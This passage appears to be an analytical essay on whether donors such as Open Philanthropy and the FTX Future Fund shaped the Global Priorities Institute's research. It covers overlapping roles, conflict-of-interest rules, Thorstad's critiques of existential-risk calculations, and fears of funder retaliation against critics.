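In *Epistemics (Part 1)* (2023), David Thorstad, then a postdoctoral philosopher at GPI, wrote that effective altruists had established research institutes at universities including Oxford and Cambridge. He argued that money on this scale buys prestige for favoured authors and topics, draws scholars to the subjects donors care about, and skews published opinion towards donors' views. He did not name GPI, but it fits his description of these institutes.

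### People with several roles

Several people connected to GPI also worked for its funders or for Effective Ventures. The GPI roles below come mainly from the institute's *Our team* page as of June 2022.

| Person | At GPI | At Effective Ventures | At a funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Beckstead | Co-author of a paper with a GPI philosopher | Founding trustee; left in August 2023 | Investigated two grants to GPI for Open Philanthropy, then ran the FTX Future Fund |
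| William MacAskill | Senior research fellow; chair of the advisory board | Founding trustee; director of Forethought | On the Future Fund's team |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Research affiliate | None known | On the Future Fund's team |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Member of the advisory board | None known | Research analyst at Open Philanthropy |
| Habiba Islam | Member of the advisory board | Adviser at 80,000 Hours, one of the charity's projects | None known |

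Effective Ventures' accounts for the year to June 2022 state that an unnamed trustee was also chief executive of the FTX Foundation. This was Beckstead, who ran the foundation's Future Fund. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) report describes the only other trustee with FTX ties as an unpaid adviser to the fund, which fits MacAskill.

Beckstead's ties to the people he was assessing began before his recorded appointment as a trustee. The accounts give the date as 1 July 2021, just after the second of the two grants he investigated. But the charity's announcement, *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards* (2023), calls him a founding board member, and in a reply MacAskill thanked him for eleven years of work on the boards. He had also worked in Oxford before joining Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy mentioned none of this on its page about the 2018 grant.

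Neither of those grants went to Effective Ventures, so Beckstead was not recommending money for a charity he helped to run. MacAskill's position was more awkward. In June 2022 he was on GPI's staff and chaired its advisory board, and that same month the Future Fund, whose team he was on, listed its grant to GPI. The money was for junior researchers, so it would not have paid his salary. It is not public whether he took part in the decision.

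The best evidence on conflict rules concerns Effective Ventures. The Charity Commission found that the charity's governing document explained how to manage conflicts of interest, but that nobody trained trustees or staff to recognise or report one. Until October 2022 the charity did not require new trustees to disclose potential conflicts. The two trustees' FTX roles made it unclear whom they were acting for at any given time. The commission nevertheless found no evidence that conflicts over the FTX Foundation's money went unmanaged or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests.

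After FTX collapsed, the charity excluded both men from decisions about the bankruptcy. Beckstead resigned nine months later because he had to stay out of so much business that he had too little left to do. These arrangements protected Effective Ventures, but the commission did not examine how GPI, Open Philanthropy or the Future Fund handled conflicts. Open Philanthropy's pages on its grants to GPI do not explain what rules applied.

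These overlaps do not show that anyone interfered with GPI's research. Lenient scrutiny was a more likely problem, since Beckstead was judging an institute whose staff included a man he had founded a charity with. GPI's advisory board included people from outside the movement's organisations. Seven of its ten members other than MacAskill were established academics, among them the economist Michael Kremer and the philosopher Onora O'Neill. A later version of *Our team* lists neither Muehlhauser nor Islam on the board.

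### Which questions researchers studied

Thorstad argues that scholars end up working on existential risk because funding is available for it, even if they don't think it is the most important subject. A well-funded institute can offer a job with no teaching, which appeals to people who would otherwise have studied something else.

His own career is an example of GPI's money changing what a philosopher studied. In a 2025 interview with the podcast Into AI Safety, he said that he started working on longtermism because it was part of a postdoctoral job he took with Hilary Greaves in 2020. He has kept working on it since leaving because he thinks the idea is influential and worth getting right.

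GPI's founders wanted to have this kind of effect. Wiblin and colleagues introduced their interview with Hutchinson by comparing her plans with the history of neoliberalism, which grew from a fringe movement in the 1940s and 1950s into a dominant school of thought by the 1980s. They attributed this partly to its leaders' heavy investment in training academics, and described GPI as a way to get universities to consider a different set of ideas. People who worry about private money in academia could cite this as a clear statement of intent.

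In its closing notice, the Global Priorities Institute described a more modest aim of promoting neglected questions among academics. Promoting a question affects what other academics work on, even without promoting a particular answer.

About 40 of the roughly 100 philosophy papers listed in that notice come under a heading that covers longtermism, existential risk and the ethics of population size. Another 22 or so are about risks from artificial intelligence or the moral status of digital minds. The list includes working papers by outsiders, so it is only a rough guide to how much GPI's own staff concentrated on these subjects.

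GPI's supporters can reply that the founders chose the mission before finding donors who liked it, which fits Hutchinson's account of the early fundraising. Any institute with a mission expects its staff to work on it, and a philosopher who wanted to study something else could apply for a different job.

The timing is less clear for longtermism in particular. When GPI opened, the University of Oxford gave animal sentience, moral uncertainty and how donors work together as examples of its topics. GPI turned to longtermism within a year, after Open Philanthropy's first award. But Greaves and MacAskill later wrote one of the best-known defences of the view, so they did not need a donor to interest them in it. There is no evidence that Open Philanthropy asked for the change.

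Even so, donors strongly influenced which questions GPI studied, because they decided whether an institute with this mission could exist at this size. They could have this influence without anyone at GPI changing their views.

### Who got the jobs

Donors could also have affected GPI's research by funding researchers who already agreed with them, without changing anyone's mind. Thorstad similarly says that bias can arise unintentionally, as funders seek out and reward work that resonates with them.

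Oxford employed GPI's staff, which gave the institute some protection from donor influence. The university set the terms of the jobs, and donors had no visible part in choosing individual fellows. On its pages about the first two grants, Open Philanthropy described the kind of posts GPI planned to fill but did not name candidates or require them to hold particular views.

Thorstad's appointment also suggests that GPI did not insist on committed longtermists. By his own account, he took up longtermism because of the job, though he was not a known opponent of the idea when he was hired. GPI's lists of applicants are not public, so there is no way to tell whether sceptics were less likely to apply, or less likely to get an offer if they did.

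The grants more clearly affected how senior GPI's researchers were. Open Philanthropy's first two awards were for early-career fellows without tenure, which makes established academics hard to dismiss. In June 2022, 10 of the 12 people that GPI listed in its philosophy and economics research teams were predoctoral or postdoctoral fellows. The other two, MacAskill and Teruji Thomas, were senior research fellows. This was partly because a permanent Oxford post needed a large endowment, but it meant that people who would soon need another job did most of the research.

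### What researchers concluded

GPI's publications are the best evidence on whether donors controlled its conclusions. Open Philanthropy came to fund the institute as part of its work on global catastrophic risks, and Thorstad spent much of his time there criticizing arguments for giving that work priority.

One of his targets was a pair of beliefs held by many effective altruists, that existential risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. The podcast episode *Astronomical Value, Existential Risk, and Billionaire Philanthropy with David Thorstad* presents the tension between these beliefs as unexpected, because a greater danger would seem to make preventing it more valuable.

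Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) starts with a simple model that shows why this can be wrong. It assumes that each century humanity survives has value *v* and that every century carries the same risk *r* of a catastrophe that ends humanity. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If the risk is 20% per century, the expected value is 4*v*. Removing all of this century's risk, while leaving the risk in later centuries unchanged, raises it to 5*v*.

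The gain is one century's value, whatever the level of risk. At 1% a century, for example, removing this century's risk raises the expected value from 99 centuries to 100. That may still be well worth paying for, but it is not astronomical. In the model, surviving this century matters less when later centuries are dangerous too, because humanity probably won't last long enough to enjoy a vast future.

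One possible reply is that humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period, and that risk will later fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad argues that this claim needs much stronger support than its defenders have given it.

In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), he turned to the calculations that other authors had used to show how valuable reducing these risks would be. The episode notes for Bio(un)ethical's *David Thorstad* list the three problems he raises:

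- **Cumulative risk.** Some authors assume that a project slightly reduces the total risk over humanity's whole future, when most projects could only reduce it for a short period. Even a tiny reduction in the total can be very demanding. For humanity to have a one in 100 million chance of surviving for a billion years, the risk in each century would have to be no more than about one in 540,000.
- **Background risk.** Preventing one catastrophe does not secure the whole future, because something else may still end it.
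- **Population.** Some estimates assume that future people will fill all the space available to them, though falling birth rates make a smaller population quite possible.

Correcting these mistakes can reduce a project's estimated value by many orders of magnitude. A donor could still have good reasons to fund it, but could no longer argue that it is far more valuable than almost anything else.

Thorstad also wrote *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, which disputes the idea that artificial intelligence will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds human intelligence. He told Into AI Safety that he chose this argument, even though he thought it was losing popularity, because respected philosophers, including David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, had done serious academic work on it. His choice seems to reflect academic standards more than donors' preferences.

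Other papers on GPI's list would be uncomfortable for a donor convinced that existential risk should come first. One, by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, is called *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective? Not in Standard Population Models*. The list also includes *The Case for Strong Longtermism* by Greaves and MacAskill, so the institute's researchers did not all hold the same position.

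These papers are strong evidence against direct control. Thorstad published in leading journals such as *Ethics* and *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, where the editors, not GPI's donors, chose the reviewers. GPI also did not cut ties with him. He edited *Essays on Longtermism* with Greaves and Jacob Barrett, and according to Bio(un)ethical he was still a senior research affiliate of GPI after moving to Vanderbilt University.

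Papers that criticise donors' views are weaker evidence against a subtler bias, because an institute could employ one prominent critic while its output still leaned, on average, towards those views. Testing for this bias would mean comparing GPI's papers with work on the same questions by similar philosophers who had other funding, though the two groups might have differed before anyone funded them. Peer review can't rule it out either, because reviewers only see the papers that people choose to write.

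The critical papers also provide little evidence that researchers were free to choose their questions, which GPI's mission had largely settled in advance. A paper that argues against longtermism still keeps to that subject, and it can even help donors who want academics to take longtermism seriously, since a debate in *Ethics* gives an idea more standing than a debate on a blog.

### What critics left unsaid

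Cremer and Kemp's experience is the best-known evidence that fear of losing money discouraged criticism. Cremer wrote that they took their paper through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, choosing about half of the reviewers because they expected disagreement. Some people tried to stop publication, largely because they feared it would offend important funders. Senior scholars told the pair privately that criticising the movement's central figures could cost them money from sources such as Open Philanthropy.

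Cremer did not know whether these fears were justified. She argued that the fears did damage either way, because researchers who expect punishment may keep quiet even if no funder would punish them. Several people thanked the authors privately and said they would not have dared to write such a paper.

Funders replied quickly. MacAskill, then on GPI's staff, apologised for what the authors had been through and offered to fund detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. A grantmaker whom others called Nick, probably Beckstead, wrote that the paper would not count against its authors or their institutions in any decision he made. Another commenter wrote that whoever had predicted a backlash "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds was also interested in paying for critiques.

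These replies make deliberate retaliation by those particular people less likely. But they were personal assurances, and a researcher deciding whether to publish would also have had to trust future grantmakers. Funders can also turn down a critic because they sincerely believe the work is poor. One commenter thought Cremer and Kemp's paper was badly argued and said that a researcher who consistently argues badly should eventually lose funding. Others pointed out that people who share a field's assumptions find it hard to tell bad criticism from criticism they dislike.

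Thorstad openly criticised effective altruism while he was still on GPI's staff. In *New blog*, Thorstad (2022) announced a blog about views and practices in the movement that he disliked, and gave his position at the institute in the first sentence. He later used Manifund, a website for funding projects, to ask for donations to the blog, and mentioned his job there too.

Thorstad's example may not tell us much about his colleagues. While still at GPI, he wrote in *Blog update* that he would become an assistant professor at Vanderbilt that autumn. From then on he had much less to fear from GPI's donors than a colleague whose contract was about to end. No GPI researcher is known to have complained publicly about pressure to keep quiet, but anyone who did keep quiet would not have left a public complaint.

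Multi-year general support helped protect academic independence. Open Philanthropy did not tie its first grant to particular papers, and a fellow whose contract was fully funded did not need a donor's approval for each project. Oxford employed the researchers, so Open Philanthropy had no direct way to dismiss one for writing an unpopular article.

This protection lasted only as long as the contract. A junior fellow would soon need a new post, and GPI needed new grants to offer one. Moving to another organisation in the field might not have reduced a fellow's reliance on Open Philanthropy, which also funded the Future of Humanity Institute and the Forethought Foundation. A permanent job in an ordinary philosophy or economics department offered more freedom, but those jobs were scarce, and fellows had to compete for them largely on the basis of their work at GPI.
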